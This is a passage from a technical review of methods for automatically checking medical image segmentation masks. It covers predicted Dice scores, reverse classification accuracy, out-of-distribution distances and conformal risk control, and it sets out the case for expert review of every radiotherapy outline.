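The most direct method is quality regression. Developers run segmentation software on scans that already have expert masks and calculate the Dice score of each result. They then train a second model to predict that score from the scan and the software's mask alone. For a new patient, who has no expert mask, the hospital flags the software's mask if the predicted score is too low.

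Kohlberger and colleagues described each mask with 42 numbers, including its volume, surface area and curvature, the brightness inside it, and how sharply that brightness changes. The predictions were much better for lungs (a correlation of 0.85) than for livers (0.54). The team also tried a strict limit on the error, equivalent to a Dice score of about 0.95, and 71% of the masks failed to meet it. The checker flagged 92% of these failures, but 255 of the 1,122 masks it accepted (23%) were also failures.

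Robinson, Oktay and colleagues (2018), in *Real-time Prediction of Segmentation Quality*, replaced the 42 numbers with a neural network that takes the scan and mask directly. They used 4,882 heart MRI scans with manual masks from UK Biobank, a large British health study. To get masks of every quality, they segmented the scans with a random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees, and limited the depth of the trees to make some masks worse. They picked 1,610 masks from each tenth of the Dice range.

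On the test masks, the predicted Dice score for the whole heart was off by 0.03 on average, and each prediction took 40 milliseconds. With failure defined as a Dice score below 0.7, the sensitivity was 97.5% and the specificity 94%. About 70% of these test masks were failures, far more than a hospital would see. If 5% of masks failed, a checker with the same sensitivity and specificity would catch about 49 of the 50 failures in 1,000 scans and raise 57 false flags, so nearly half of its flags would be correct.

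Robinson and colleagues' network is less accurate on good masks than its average error suggests. For the heart muscle, the error was 0.027 when the true Dice score was below 0.5 but 0.083 when it was above. They acknowledge that the network is insensitive to small boundary differences and cannot reliably rank two masks of similar quality. It would be useful for finding very poor masks, but not for enforcing a limit of a few per cent on muscle area.

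### Testing the mask on other patients

Reverse classification accuracy (RCA) uses the questionable mask as training data. Valindria, Lavdas and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Classification Accuracy*, set out the steps:

1. The segmentation software outlines a structure in the new scan.
2. A second segmentation method learns from this one scan and its mask, as if the mask were correct.
3. The second method outlines the same structure in a set of reference scans that have expert masks.
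4. Its highest Dice score on any reference scan becomes the predicted Dice score of the new mask.

Suppose the mask leaves out the lower half of the liver but is otherwise correct. Its true Dice score is 2 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67. A method that learns from this mask will tend to leave out the lower half in the reference scans too, and score about 0.67 there. Valindria and colleagues use the highest score instead of the average because a method that has learned from one patient works only on patients with similar anatomy, so a low score on a very different patient is not evidence against the mask.

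They tested RCA on whole-body MRI scans of 35 healthy volunteers, with 15 structures in each. The best version of the second method warped the new scan to line up with a reference scan and moved the mask along with it, without training in the usual sense. The predicted and true Dice scores correlated at 0.96 to 0.97, depending on the segmentation software, and differed by 0.05 to 0.07 on average. As with Bayesian QuickNAT, these correlations combine easy and hard structures, so they probably overstate how well RCA ranks masks of the same organ.

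Valindria and colleagues also deliberately degraded a random forest to test whether RCA would detect the failures. It detected them for most organs but not for the bladder, which is very bright on one of the MRI types used. Even a bad bladder mask apparently contained enough bright pixels for the second method to find the bladder in at least one reference scan. RCA was also nearly useless for surface distances. In a version that used a random forest instead of warping, the correlation was 0.19 for the Hausdorff distance and 0.02 for the average surface distance. RCA would therefore be a poor way to find a thin spur on a large organ.

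Large research collections were an obvious use for RCA because nobody can inspect tens of thousands of masks by eye. *Automated Quality Control in Image Segmentation* (2019) applied it to UK Biobank's heart scans. The main obstacle was time, as Robinson and colleagues reported that RCA took 11 minutes per segmentation with 100 reference scans.

*ConfIC-RCA* (Cosarinsky, Billot and colleagues, 2025) made this check much faster by using in-context models, which are general segmentation networks that take one image and its mask as an example and label another image without further training. It also compares each new image with only the eight most similar reference images instead of all of them. Checking one image took 0.37 seconds with UniverSeg and 0.70 seconds with SAM 2, compared with about a minute for warping. These times are for 2D images, including single slices from CT scans, so a full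 3D scan would take longer.

Across ten datasets, the in-context versions predicted Dice scores about as well as warping, and sometimes better. On microscope images of cell nuclei, where warping failed completely, the correlation with SAM 2 was about 0.76. That is encouraging because RCA had worked poorly on irregular structures. When DeVries and Taylor tried it on skin lesions, its AUROC for finding failures was only 0.54, barely better than chance, which they attributed to the wide variety in the lesions' shape, size and position.

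### Learning what a good mask looks like

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. If it has trained only on good masks, it should rebuild bad ones less accurately. Zenk and colleagues describe a 2019 method that trains an autoencoder only on expert masks and uses its loss, which includes the rebuilding error, as a warning score. This score can flag a mask that shows the liver in three pieces. But because it is computed without the scan, it can't show whether a normal-looking outline fits the patient or whether a strange outline correctly shows unusual anatomy.

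Wang, Tarroni and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Generative Model-based Quality Control for Cardiac MRI Segmentation*, trained their autoencoder on heart scans paired with good masks. It compresses each pair into eight numbers. To check a new mask, the software compresses the mask and its scan, rebuilds the pair from the eight numbers, and measures the difference from the original. It then adjusts the numbers step by step to reduce the difference. The mask from the closest pair the autoencoder can produce stands in for the missing expert mask, and its overlap with the mask under test is the predicted Dice score.

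The team compared this method with two forms of quality regression, one using Kohlberger's 42 numbers and the other using a neural network. They trained all three on UK Biobank scans, then tested them on 500 more scans from UK Biobank and 100 from ACDC, another collection, in which most people had heart disease.

| Checker | UK Biobank: mean error | UK Biobank: correlation | ACDC: mean error | ACDC: correlation |
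|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression from 42 numbers | 0.100 | 0.91 | 0.182 | 0.73 |
| Regression with a neural network | 0.061 | 0.97 | 0.165 | 0.97 |
| Autoencoder | 0.067 | 0.96 | 0.033 | 0.97 |

The autoencoder's predictions stayed accurate on the new collection, while the neural network's mean error nearly tripled. The network's correlation did not fall, however, because its predictions were off by a similar amount for nearly every scan. It still ranked the masks as well as the autoencoder did, so a hospital that reviews the lowest-scoring 10% of masks would lose little by using it. But flagging every mask with a predicted Dice score below 0.7 could produce far too many flags or far too few, and the hospital would have to reset that threshold using local scans with expert masks.

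### Measuring how unfamiliar a scan is

Another kind of checker ignores the mask and asks whether the scan resembles the training data. González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures*, take the features that nnU-Net computes at the end of its contracting half, where the network has condensed each part of the scan into a list of numbers. They calculate the mean *μ* and covariance matrix *Σ* of these features over the training scans. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new feature vector *z* is then

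*D*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

Unlike ordinary distance, Mahalanobis distance accounts for which features usually rise and fall together. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second point's distance is larger because its two features differ from the mean in opposite directions, which is rare when features are so strongly correlated.

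There are too many raw features for this calculation, so González and colleagues average neighbouring values until fewer than 10,000 remain. The covariance matrix then takes a minute or two to compute, compared with almost two hours for 20,000 values. Shrinking the features also helps statistically, as *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes, because distances become less informative in very high dimensions. nnU-Net processes a scan in overlapping patches, so the software calculates a distance for each patch and combines them into one score for the scan. It flags the scan if the score is higher than those of 95% of the training scans.

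González and colleagues trained an nnU-Net on 160 chest CT scans of people with Covid-19 and tested the score on 70 scans from two other collections. The score failed to flag 4% of these outside scans, compared with 79% for Monte Carlo dropout and 77% for test-time augmentation. Its AUROC for telling outside scans from familiar ones was 0.96, compared with 0.75 for dropout and 0.74 for augmentation.

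This is strong evidence that the distance detects unfamiliar scans, but an unfamiliar scan can still have a good mask. As Zenk and colleagues point out, every scan at a new hospital is technically outside the training data, though the network will fail on only some of them. González and colleagues found that their method flagged outside scans with obvious lesions that the network had segmented well, and missed familiar scans with small or unusual lesions that it had segmented badly. On an in-house collection, the method flagged 86% of the scans from people with Covid-19, the disease the network had trained on. A hospital with similar results would have to review nearly every scan.

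A smaller summary of the features may be enough. *Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) reduced each 3D scan to two numbers and reports that these were sufficient to detect scans that its model segmented poorly.

The Mahalanobis distance is only partly independent of the segmentation model because it uses the network's features, though not its output. If training has made those features insensitive to whatever makes a scan unusual, the distance may not reflect it either.

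### Giving the checker an uncertainty map

A checker can also use the model's own uncertainty. DeVries and Taylor trained a second network to predict the Jaccard index of a skin-lesion mask from three inputs: the image, the mask and a map of the first network's uncertainty at each pixel. Without the map, the checker's AUROC for finding failures was 0.80. With the map, it was 0.88, whether the map came from 20 dropout runs or from the highest softmax probability in a single run. The 20 runs therefore had no advantage over one, at least for these images.

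Most of the bad masks that DeVries and Taylor's checker rated highly had corrupted or careless expert labels, so some of those masks may have been better than their official scores indicated. The checker also seldom predicted a Jaccard index below 0.2. It had been trained on the same images as the segmentation network, which produced few very bad masks on those images.

Sikha, Riera-Marín and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Segmentation Quality Prediction via Deep Learning Bayesian Modeling*, extended this design to predict the Dice score for 2,500 skin images and 130 liver CT scans. They used dropout, an ensemble and test-time augmentation to generate repeated predictions, from which they made maps of the highest average probability, entropy, mutual information, and another measure of disagreement. They also varied the checker's other inputs. The table shows results for the highest-probability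 map, using dropout for skin lesions and the ensemble for livers. *R*² is the share of the variation in true Dice scores that the predictions explain.

| Inputs to the checker | Skin: *R*² | Skin: correlation | Liver: *R*² | Liver: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map and mask | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Map and scan | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Map, mask and scan | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

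The mask seems to matter much more than the scan once the checker has an uncertainty map. But some of the numbers cannot be right, because by the paper's formulas *R*² cannot exceed the square of the correlation, which is 0.32 for livers in the second row. The paper's headline result for livers, from test-time augmentation, has the same problem, with an *R*² of 0.85 and a correlation of 0.65.

Sikha and colleagues also state that their method beats earlier ones on skin lesions, with a typical error of 0.132 against 0.167 or more. But their figures for the earlier methods are identical to those DeVries and Taylor reported for predicting the Jaccard index on a different set of images. The skin correlations may also overstate how well the checker works, because the segmentation network had trained for only five passes through the data and some of its masks had Dice scores below 0.1. Quality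 is easier to predict when it varies so widely. DeVries and Taylor's smaller experiment is better evidence that the map helps, because it compared checkers with and without the map on the same images.

### Failed examples, unfamiliar scans and upkeep

Quality regression needs bad masks to learn from, but a good segmentation model produces few. Researchers usually make bad masks on purpose, with shallow decision trees, half-trained networks or added noise. Valindria and colleagues doubted that such masks resemble real failures. Zenk and colleagues use more realistic masks, which nnU-Net's cross-validation networks produce for scans held back from their training. They also shift, rotate or stretch some of these masks at random to get a wider range of scores. RCA, autoencoders and the Mahalanobis distance avoid the problem because they need only good examples.

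A checker may also fail on the same unfamiliar scans as the segmentation model. The ACDC test shows that this can happen with quality regression, and RCA depends on having reference scans that resemble the new one. The autoencoder stayed accurate in that test, which supports using a separate checker, but the test covered only one structure in 100 people. A hospital could run a Mahalanobis check first and distrust the predicted Dice score for any scan that looks unfamiliar.

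Finally, the checker is a second model that somebody has to maintain. How much work that takes depends on the checking method, especially when the hospital replaces its segmentation model.

| Checker | Needs bad masks for training | Work after a change of segmentation model |
|---|---|---|
| Quality regression | Yes | New test, and probably retraining |
| Quality regression with an uncertainty map | Yes | Retraining |
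| RCA | No | New test |
| Autoencoder | No | New test |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | New mean, covariance and threshold |

Robinson and colleagues concede that their network probably learned the typical errors of random forests, and they propose training on masks from several methods. But retraining may not always be necessary. Kohlberger and colleagues tried their checker on masks from a completely different segmentation program and found correlations that matched to the first decimal place. In-context RCA needs the least upkeep, since one general model can check many organs if the hospital has a few reference scans for each.

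Even a checker that is easy to maintain has to work better than ensemble disagreement. Zenk and colleagues compared it with quality regression and the Mahalanobis distance on several datasets, and found that the pairwise Dice score between ensemble members did best.

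## The view that a threshold needs a statistical guarantee

A hospital may not know where to set the threshold even when a score ranks masks well. Suppose the pairwise Dice between five networks has a correlation of 0.9 with the true Dice score. If the hospital accepts every scan with a pairwise Dice above 0.85, the correlation alone doesn't determine whether one accepted mask in a hundred is bad or one in ten. Rimez, Lee and Barragan-Montero (2026), in *Towards meaningful evaluation of uncertainty-aware segmentation workflows for medical applications*, criticize the area under the risk-coverage curve for the same reason, because it covers all possible thresholds and a hospital has to use one. They want to know what share of masks a hospital can use without review if it tolerates failures in 5% of cases.

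Researchers who take this view will use any score, but they object to thresholds chosen by percentile or validation performance with no statement about the errors that will go unflagged. Small samples can be very misleading. If a hospital checks 50 accepted masks and finds no failures, the true failure rate among accepted masks could still be as high as 5.8% (the upper 95% confidence limit).

### Split conformal prediction

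Conformal prediction turns a score into a statement with a known error rate. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing it in the late 1990s. The "split" version needs a trained model and a calibration set of scans with expert masks that were not used in training.

Suppose a checker predicts Dice scores, and a hospital has 19 calibration scans. For each scan, the hospital calculates how far the prediction exceeded the true Dice score, and the largest excess is 0.12. If a new scan comes from the same source as the other 19, its excess is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. There is therefore at least a 95% chance that the new mask's true Dice score is no more than 0.12 below the prediction. If the checker predicts 0.85, this lower bound is 0.73.

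For *n* calibration scans and an error rate *α*, the method takes the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉-th smallest calibration value, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 scans and an error rate of 5%, this is the 19th smallest value, which is also the largest. With 99 scans it is the 95th smallest, so a few extreme scans no longer determine the result.

*Conformal Performance Range Prediction for Segmentation Output Quality Control* (2024) applies this idea by giving each mask a range that contains its true Dice score with a chosen probability. A hospital could flag every mask whose range extends below 0.7. A mask with a true score below 0.7 would then go unflagged only if its range did not contain that score, so with 95% ranges, this would happen in at most 5% of all scans.

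The argument works even if the model is inaccurate, and for scores with any distribution, but it requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration scans and the new scan is equally probable. Independent draws from one population of patients satisfy this condition. A scan from a new scanner may violate it, and a scan of a new patient does violate it if the calibration set contains many scans of the same few people.

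### Conformal risk control

Split conformal prediction controls how often something goes wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended it to losses of varying size, such as the share of a tumour that a mask misses. Let *λ* be a setting that makes the system more cautious as it rises, let *L_i*(*λ*) be the loss on calibration scan *i*, and let *B* be the largest possible loss. The rule chooses the smallest *λ* for which

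(*L*_1(*λ*) + … + *L_n*(*λ*) + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

If the hospital knew the new scan's losses, it could choose a setting at which the mean loss of all *n* + 1 scans was at most *α*. Under exchangeability, the new scan is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so its expected loss would equal that mean. The hospital doesn't know those losses, so the formula uses the worst possible value, *B*, which can only make the setting more cautious.

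When there are many calibration scans, the method keeps the average error only slightly below the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a polyp model on 1,000 colonoscopy images, with a limit of 10% on the average share of a polyp missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed on the remaining 781 images was 9.87%.

With few scans the extra *B* matters a great deal. Even if every calibration loss is zero, the left side of the formula is *B*/(*n* + 1), so the rule cannot meet the limit unless

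*n* ≥ *B*/*α* − 1

If the loss is at most 1, a 5% limit needs at least 1/0.05 − 1 = 19 calibration scans and a 1% limit needs 99. With fewer scans, the rule defaults to its most cautious setting, which may mean reviewing everything. With exactly 19 scans, the 5% limit allows no loss on any of them. With 100 scans, it allows a mean calibration loss of up to (0.05 × 101 − 1) / 100 = 4.05%.

The loss must also never rise as the system becomes more cautious. The share of a tumour missed meets this condition, because enlarging a mask never increases it. The error 1 − Dice does not, because enlarging a mask can first raise the Dice score and then lower it. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that, for such losses, the rule can leave the real risk close to *B* however low the limit is. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) has since given guarantees for losses of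 this kind.

### Control on average and with high probability

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the guarantee averages over the calibration data as well as the new case. A hospital has only one calibration set. With a 5% limit, one set might lead to a threshold with a true risk of 3% and another to one with 7%, and the average would still be 5%.

Under a stronger guarantee, the average risk on future scans is at most *α* with a probability of at least 1 − *δ* over the choice of calibration set. This requires more data. If all calibration losses are zero, a standard bound requires (1 − *α*)^*n* ≤ *δ*, where *n* is the number of calibration scans. With *δ* = 10%, a 10% risk limit requires 22 scans and a 5% limit requires 45, as Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026) report in *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*. The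 table adds the number for a 1% limit, calculated with the same formula.

| Limit on the risk | Fewest scans, control on average | Fewest scans, control with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 22 |
| 5% | 19 | 45 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 |

These minimums assume perfect results on the calibration scans, so a useful threshold usually needs more scans. Both guarantees also concern averages over future patients, so neither limits the error for a particular patient.

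### Guarantees about the mask itself

Some methods use calibration to change the mask. In *Conformal Lesion Segmentation for 3D Medical Images*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace the usual probability cut-off of 0.5 with a calibrated one. For each calibration scan, they find the highest cut-off at which the mask misses no more than a chosen share of the lesion. They then pick a cut-off low enough to meet that limit on most of the calibration scans.

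Tan and colleagues tested this on six collections of 3D scans with five networks. On kidney lesions, the usual cut-off missed 49% to 58% of the lesion on average, depending on the network. They then calibrated the cut-off so that at least 80% of scans should have no more than 20% of the lesion missed. The average missed share fell to 9% to 11%. A lower cut-off also makes the mask include more healthy tissue.

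The guarantee can make the mask far larger when the limit is strict and the calibration set is small. In *Anatomically-Aware Conformal Prediction for Medical Image Segmentation with Random Walks*, Gaillochet, Desrosiers and Lombaert (2026) limited the missed share of the heart's right ventricle using 20 calibration images. With a 10% limit, standard conformal risk control made the mask about 2.4 times as large. With a 5% limit, it made the mask about 20 times as large, and the mean Dice score fell from 0.83 to 0.11. At 5%, the formula allows the missed shares of all 20 ventricles to add up to only 0.05 × 21 − 1 = 0.05, so the mask has to cover nearly every ventricle completely. Their own method, which spreads probability between pixels with similar image features, kept the growth to about 3 times, but the Dice score was still only 0.50.

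Mossina and Friedrich (2025), in *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction*, go in the opposite direction and shrink the mask until few wrong pixels remain. Using 250 polyp images for calibration, they aimed to keep the wrong pixels left in the mask to at most 1% of the original mask's area in at least 90% of new images. Raising the probability cut-off met the 1% limit in 93% of images but kept only 53% of the mask on average, although 87% of the original mask was correct. The method marks the removed part as uncertain, so an expert could review only that area.

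### Guarantees about which scans an expert sees

Rimez and colleagues calibrate the decision to review a mask and do not change the mask itself. A hospital chooses a minimum Dice score, *Q*, and a risk tolerance, *R*, which is the largest allowed share of all scans whose masks are substandard (Dice below *Q*) but accepted. The method ranks the substandard masks by the model's certainty and sets the threshold as low as *R* allows. With 100 scans and a tolerance of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-highest certainty among the substandard masks.

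The automation gain is the share of scans whose masks are both good and accepted. To allow for small test sets, it is recalculated on many random resamples of the scans and reported as a lower 95% bound.

They trained networks on four collections of scans, one of brain MRI (BraTS) and three of CT (pancreas, lung and abdomen). They estimated certainty using dropout, a ten-member ensemble, test-time augmentation, or a network that also reconstructs its input. For the first three methods, certainty was the average Dice score between each separate prediction and the averaged prediction.

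In the worked example, on abdominal CT with test-time augmentation, *Q* is 0.7 and *R* is 5%. The system would accept good masks for at least 27% of scans, with an average Dice score of at least 0.82. If it also accepts substandard masks for the full 5% of scans allowed, about 68% of scans go to an expert.

Rimez and colleagues describe this result as fewer than 5% of "automated segmentations" having a Dice score below 0.7. That description is too favourable if "automated segmentations" means the masks that skip review. The system accepts about 32% of scans, and accepted scans with substandard masks could make up 5% of all scans, or about 16% of those accepted. The 16% is the relevant figure for a doctor who uses accepted masks without looking at them.

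The results varied greatly between collections. With a tolerance of 3% and a minimum Dice score of 0.7, the lower bound on the automation gain was above 50% for brain tumours, but raising the minimum to 0.8 reduced it to 40% or less. For the pancreas, the lower bound was below 3% for most combinations of network and uncertainty method. The system was therefore not guaranteed to accept even as many good masks as bad ones, and a hospital would do better to review every pancreas mask.

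The procedure has no explicit correction for sample size, but the way it chooses the threshold already controls the risk on average. If the threshold is the certainty of the fifth most confident failure (a substandard mask) among 100 scans, a new scan can become an accepted failure only if it ranks among the five most confident failures out of 101 scans. The probability of this is at most 5/101, or 4.95%. But this limit applies to the average over calibration sets, and if failures are common enough for the average risk to reach it, about 44% of calibration sets will produce a threshold with a true risk above 5%. To be 90% sure of staying below 5%, the hospital would have to use the certainty of the second most confident failure and review more scans.

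Rimez and colleagues chose the threshold and measured the results on the same scans, so their experiments do not show what the risk would be at that threshold on new scans.

*Conformal Alignment* (2024) limits the false discovery rate, the average share of accepted outputs that are bad. Its tests covered question answering and written radiology reports. The method requires only a score and a definition of a bad output, so it could also work for masks. In the abdominal example, a 5% limit on this rate would be much stricter than Rimez and colleagues' 5%. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) extends such guarantees from yes-or-no failures to losses of varying size.

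### Guarantees about which regions an expert sees

An expert may need to check only part of a mask. In *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control*, Paul, Shovo and Lee (2026) highlight the pixels most likely to be wrong and leave the mask unchanged. A separate network estimates the risk of error at each pixel from the image, the segmentation probability, the mask and the distance to the predicted outline. They trained it on errors that segmentation networks made on images held back from those networks' training.

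Conformal risk control then sets how many pixels to highlight so that, on average, the system leaves at most 20% of an image's wrong pixels unhighlighted. Most errors lie in a thin strip along the outline, so a single threshold can meet this limit by covering the strip while missing errors elsewhere. These include missed parts of a lesion and false detections, which a reviewer who follows the outline is likely to overlook. Paul and colleagues therefore calibrate one threshold for pixels within five pixels of the predicted outline and another for the rest of the image.

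They tested this on 325 photographs of skin lesions and 98 breast ultrasound images, with separate calibration sets of 324 and 97 images.

| | Skin: one threshold | Skin: two thresholds | Breast: one threshold | Breast: two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed, whole image | 18.1% | 19.0% | 17.9% | 18.8% |
| Errors missed near the outline | 13.7% | 18.8% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Errors missed elsewhere | 31.8% | 19.3% | 36.4% | 20.9% |
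| Average area highlighted | 9.8% | 11.4% | 15.1% | 20.0% |
| Area highlighted, 95th percentile | 19.6% | 23.5% | 27.2% | 38.5% |

With one threshold, the system met its overall limit but missed about a third of the errors away from the outline. Separate thresholds for errors near the outline and away from it brought the miss rate close to 20% in both regions, but the system highlighted more of the image. The improvement did not come just from the extra highlighting, because when Paul and colleagues highlighted the riskiest 11.4% of every skin image without separate thresholds, the system still missed 33.1% of the errors away from the outline.

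The breast result of 20.9% is slightly over the limit, which is permitted because the guarantee applies only to the average. Only 49 of the 97 calibration images had errors away from the outline, as did only 52 test images. When Paul and colleagues divided the calibration and test images at random 500 times, the average was 19.3%, but 43% of the divisions gave a result above 20%. The breast collection also lacks patient identifiers, so several images may show the same person, and exchangeability has to be assumed.

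They also tried a stricter version, in which no more than 5% of the images with errors in a region should have over 20% of those errors missed. It highlighted 23.7% of the average skin image and 38.6% of the average breast image, about twice as much as before. Lowering the original limit from 20% to 10% had nearly as large an effect, highlighting 18.9% of the average skin image and 30.9% of the average breast image.

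Calibration can make a poor score safe, but only by requiring more review. When Paul and colleagues replaced their risk network with a simple one that uses only a few neighbouring pixels, the skin results still met both limits, but the highlighted area rose from 11.4% to 17.8%. A system that flags everything meets any limit, so a guarantee is informative only alongside the amount of review it requires.

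### Large errors and neglected groups

Limiting how often errors occur does not limit their size. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Control Certifies Rates, Not Magnitudes*, studied software that outlines a fetus's skull on ultrasound, fits an ellipse to the outline and reports the head circumference. The software rejects images whose outline is too incomplete. The researchers calibrated this check so that no more than 10% of reported measurements should be wrong by 7 mm or more.

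The software answered on about 72% of the 156 test images and met the limit easily, with gross errors in 2.4% of its answers. One of those errors was 271 mm. The software had fitted a small ellipse to a bright arc on the skull and reported a circumference of 53 mm, when the true value was 325 mm. The check accepted the small outline because it was nearly complete. In a second split of the data, a different image produced an error of 233 mm.

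A simple plausibility check worked better than a stricter threshold. The software already rejected circumferences below 50 mm. Raising this minimum to 55 mm reduced the largest error to about 11 mm in both tests and lowered coverage by at most 0.4 percentage points. Removing the same errors with the completeness score would have lowered coverage by 19 percentage points in one test and 12 in the other. The 55 mm minimum is just above the wrong measurements, so choosing it partly depended on knowing about those failures. But a minimum of 70 mm, which Yang and colleagues justify from anatomy, also kept coverage at 69% and 74%. Hospitals could set similar limits on the volume of a liver or kidney.

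The average failure rate can also be acceptable when the system works badly for one group of patients. Suppose accepted failures occur in 3% of ordinary scans and 23% of scans with barium in the stomach. If barium scans make up a tenth of the total, the overall rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23% = 5%, and a 5% guarantee holds. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (Luo and Zhou, 2025) describes the same problem between images, where conformal risk control can leave some with very high missed shares and others with almost none.

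A hospital can calibrate separately for each group it can identify in advance, as Paul and colleagues do for regions, but each group then needs its own calibration scans. A 5% limit on average requires at least 19 scans per group, or 190 for ten groups, and a rare group may take years to reach 19.

### What happens at another hospital

A new scanner or patient group breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer holds. *Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026) reports this failure in retinal blood vessel segmentation across three image collections from different cameras and populations. The software's output may not reveal the problem, because measuring the real risk requires expert masks from the new site.

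Paul and colleagues applied their skin-lesion thresholds unchanged to 200 images from another collection. The share of errors missed away from the outline was 26.2%, above the 20% limit. They then recalibrated the two thresholds on 100 of the new images and tested them on the other 100, repeating this for 100 random splits. The average share missed fell to 19.3%, while the highlighted area rose from 13.9% to 16.2%.

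Adhikary and colleagues tested this in more detail on abdominal CT. They used an nnU-Net trained on AMOS, a research collection, and calibrated a separate probability cut-off for each of 12 organs on 236 AMOS scans, aiming for a 90% probability that the model would miss no more than 10% of an organ's voxels on average. Separate cut-offs were necessary even within AMOS, because the model missed more than this limit for six of the organs at the usual cut-off of 0.5.

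They then applied the same cut-offs to 163 scans from RAOS, a hospital collection that includes cancer patients and people who have had organs partly or fully removed. Seven of the 12 organs exceeded the 10% limit. The table shows six examples and how many RAOS scans it took to set a new, usable cut-off. Adhikary and colleagues count a cut-off as usable if it keeps to the limit and at least half of the voxels it marks belong to the organ.

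| Organ | Missed on AMOS | Missed on RAOS | Local scans for a usable cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 6.3% | 8.5% | 25 |
| Stomach | 6.1% | 8.5% | 25 |
| Right kidney | 6.4% | 14.3% | 25 |
| Pancreas | 6.3% | 15.2% | About 40 |
| Gallbladder | 6.3% | 16.1% | More than 100 |
| Duodenum | 6.3% | 29.7% | More than 100 |

Both adrenal glands stayed within the limit, but their masks were useless. The calibrated cut-off was zero, so each mask covered the entire scan and missed nothing. Larger masks can also make a system look robust. When Adhikary and colleagues calibrated on only 59 AMOS scans, typically two organs exceeded the limit on RAOS instead of seven, because the smaller sample led to lower cut-offs and so to larger masks.

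Surgery does not seem to explain the failures. The average missed share was 11.1% for patients with no organ removed, 11.1% after partial removal and 12.2% after full removal. The scans lack detailed records of scanners and protocols, so the cause remains unknown.

The number of local scans needed also depends on the type of guarantee. For the six easiest organs, a guarantee that holds with 90% probability needed 25 scans with a newer statistical bound and 30 to 40 with an older one. A guarantee that holds only on average needed 10 to 15, but it left more patients with large errors. Even with 25 calibration scans, up to 17.4% of individual scans under the average guarantee had more than 10% of an organ missed, compared with at most 1.0% under the newer high-probability bound. In the worst cases under the average guarantee, the mask missed almost the whole organ. Covering all 12 organs with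 one guarantee roughly doubles the number of scans required.

These figures come from one network and one new site. Each local scan needs expert outlines, which a radiotherapy department may already have from earlier treatment plans. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends that hospitals accept masks automatically only after testing a fixed threshold on outside data, broken down by subgroup, and that they send cases outside the tested range to an expert. Adhikary and colleagues propose a trial along similar lines that would use about 25 local scans to calibrate the six easiest organs and require manual review of the other six in every patient.

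## The view that an expert should review every case

In radiotherapy, it is already common for a radiation oncologist (a doctor who treats cancer with radiation) to check every outline that software draws and correct any errors before anyone plans a dose. On this view, an uncertainty map may show the doctor where to look first, but the doctor should still review every outline, even those with low uncertainty scores.

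### Why radiotherapy departments check everything

The outline determines where the radiation goes. In the prostate treatments studied in *Clinical Use of a Commercial Artificial Intelligence-Based Software for Autocontouring* (Hoque, Pirrone and colleagues, 2023), planners enlarge the outlined prostate by 5 mm, but only 3 mm towards the back, and prescribe the full dose to the enlarged volume. For head and neck cancer, they also set a maximum dose for organs such as the brainstem. If the outline leaves out part of the brainstem, the limit does not apply to that part. Each plan covers 20 treatment sessions for the prostate or 33 for the head and neck, so an error in the outline can recur at every session.

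The doctor is also responsible for the outline. Hoque and colleagues write that people are fully responsible for using AI, and that the oncologist has clinical responsibility for the contours. A doctor can't easily take responsibility for an outline nobody has looked at. If a flagging rule catches 80% of failures, one failure in five still reaches the patient. A statistical guarantee limits how often this happens but doesn't identify the patients affected.

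Reviewing a segmentation is much faster than drawing one by hand, which makes full review less of a burden. The table gives average times from Hoque and colleagues and from Ma, Fu and colleagues. *CT-based deep learning auto-segmentation of high-risk clinical target volume* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers cervical brachytherapy, a treatment that places a radiation source inside the body close to the tumour.

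| Treatment | Outlining by hand | Automatic outlines plus review | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 23 min | 6.4 min | 72% |
| Head and neck | 150 min | 23.6 min | 84% |
| Cervix (brachytherapy) | 24.3 min | 3.2 min | 87% |

A department therefore gets most of the time saving while still reviewing every case. Dropping all review would save at most another 6.4 minutes per prostate patient, and a flagging rule would save less.

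Reviewing every case also shows how well the software is working. Each correction records a possible error, so a department can notice if corrections become more common after it buys a new scanner. If doctors see only flagged cases, they learn nothing about errors in the accepted ones. Full review produces approved outlines that the department could use to calibrate a threshold for flagging. However, outlines that started as the software's own tend to make it look more accurate than it is.

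### Full review in practice

*Retrospective Validation and Clinical Implementation of Automated Contouring of Organs at Risk* (McCarroll, Beadle and colleagues, 2018) describes how MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston introduced automatic outlines for head and neck cancer. The software aligned each new scan with scans of 12 earlier patients and merged the outlines from those scans, without using deep learning. It covered eight types of organ, chosen after a small test in which others, such as the optic nerves and oesophagus, gave worse results.

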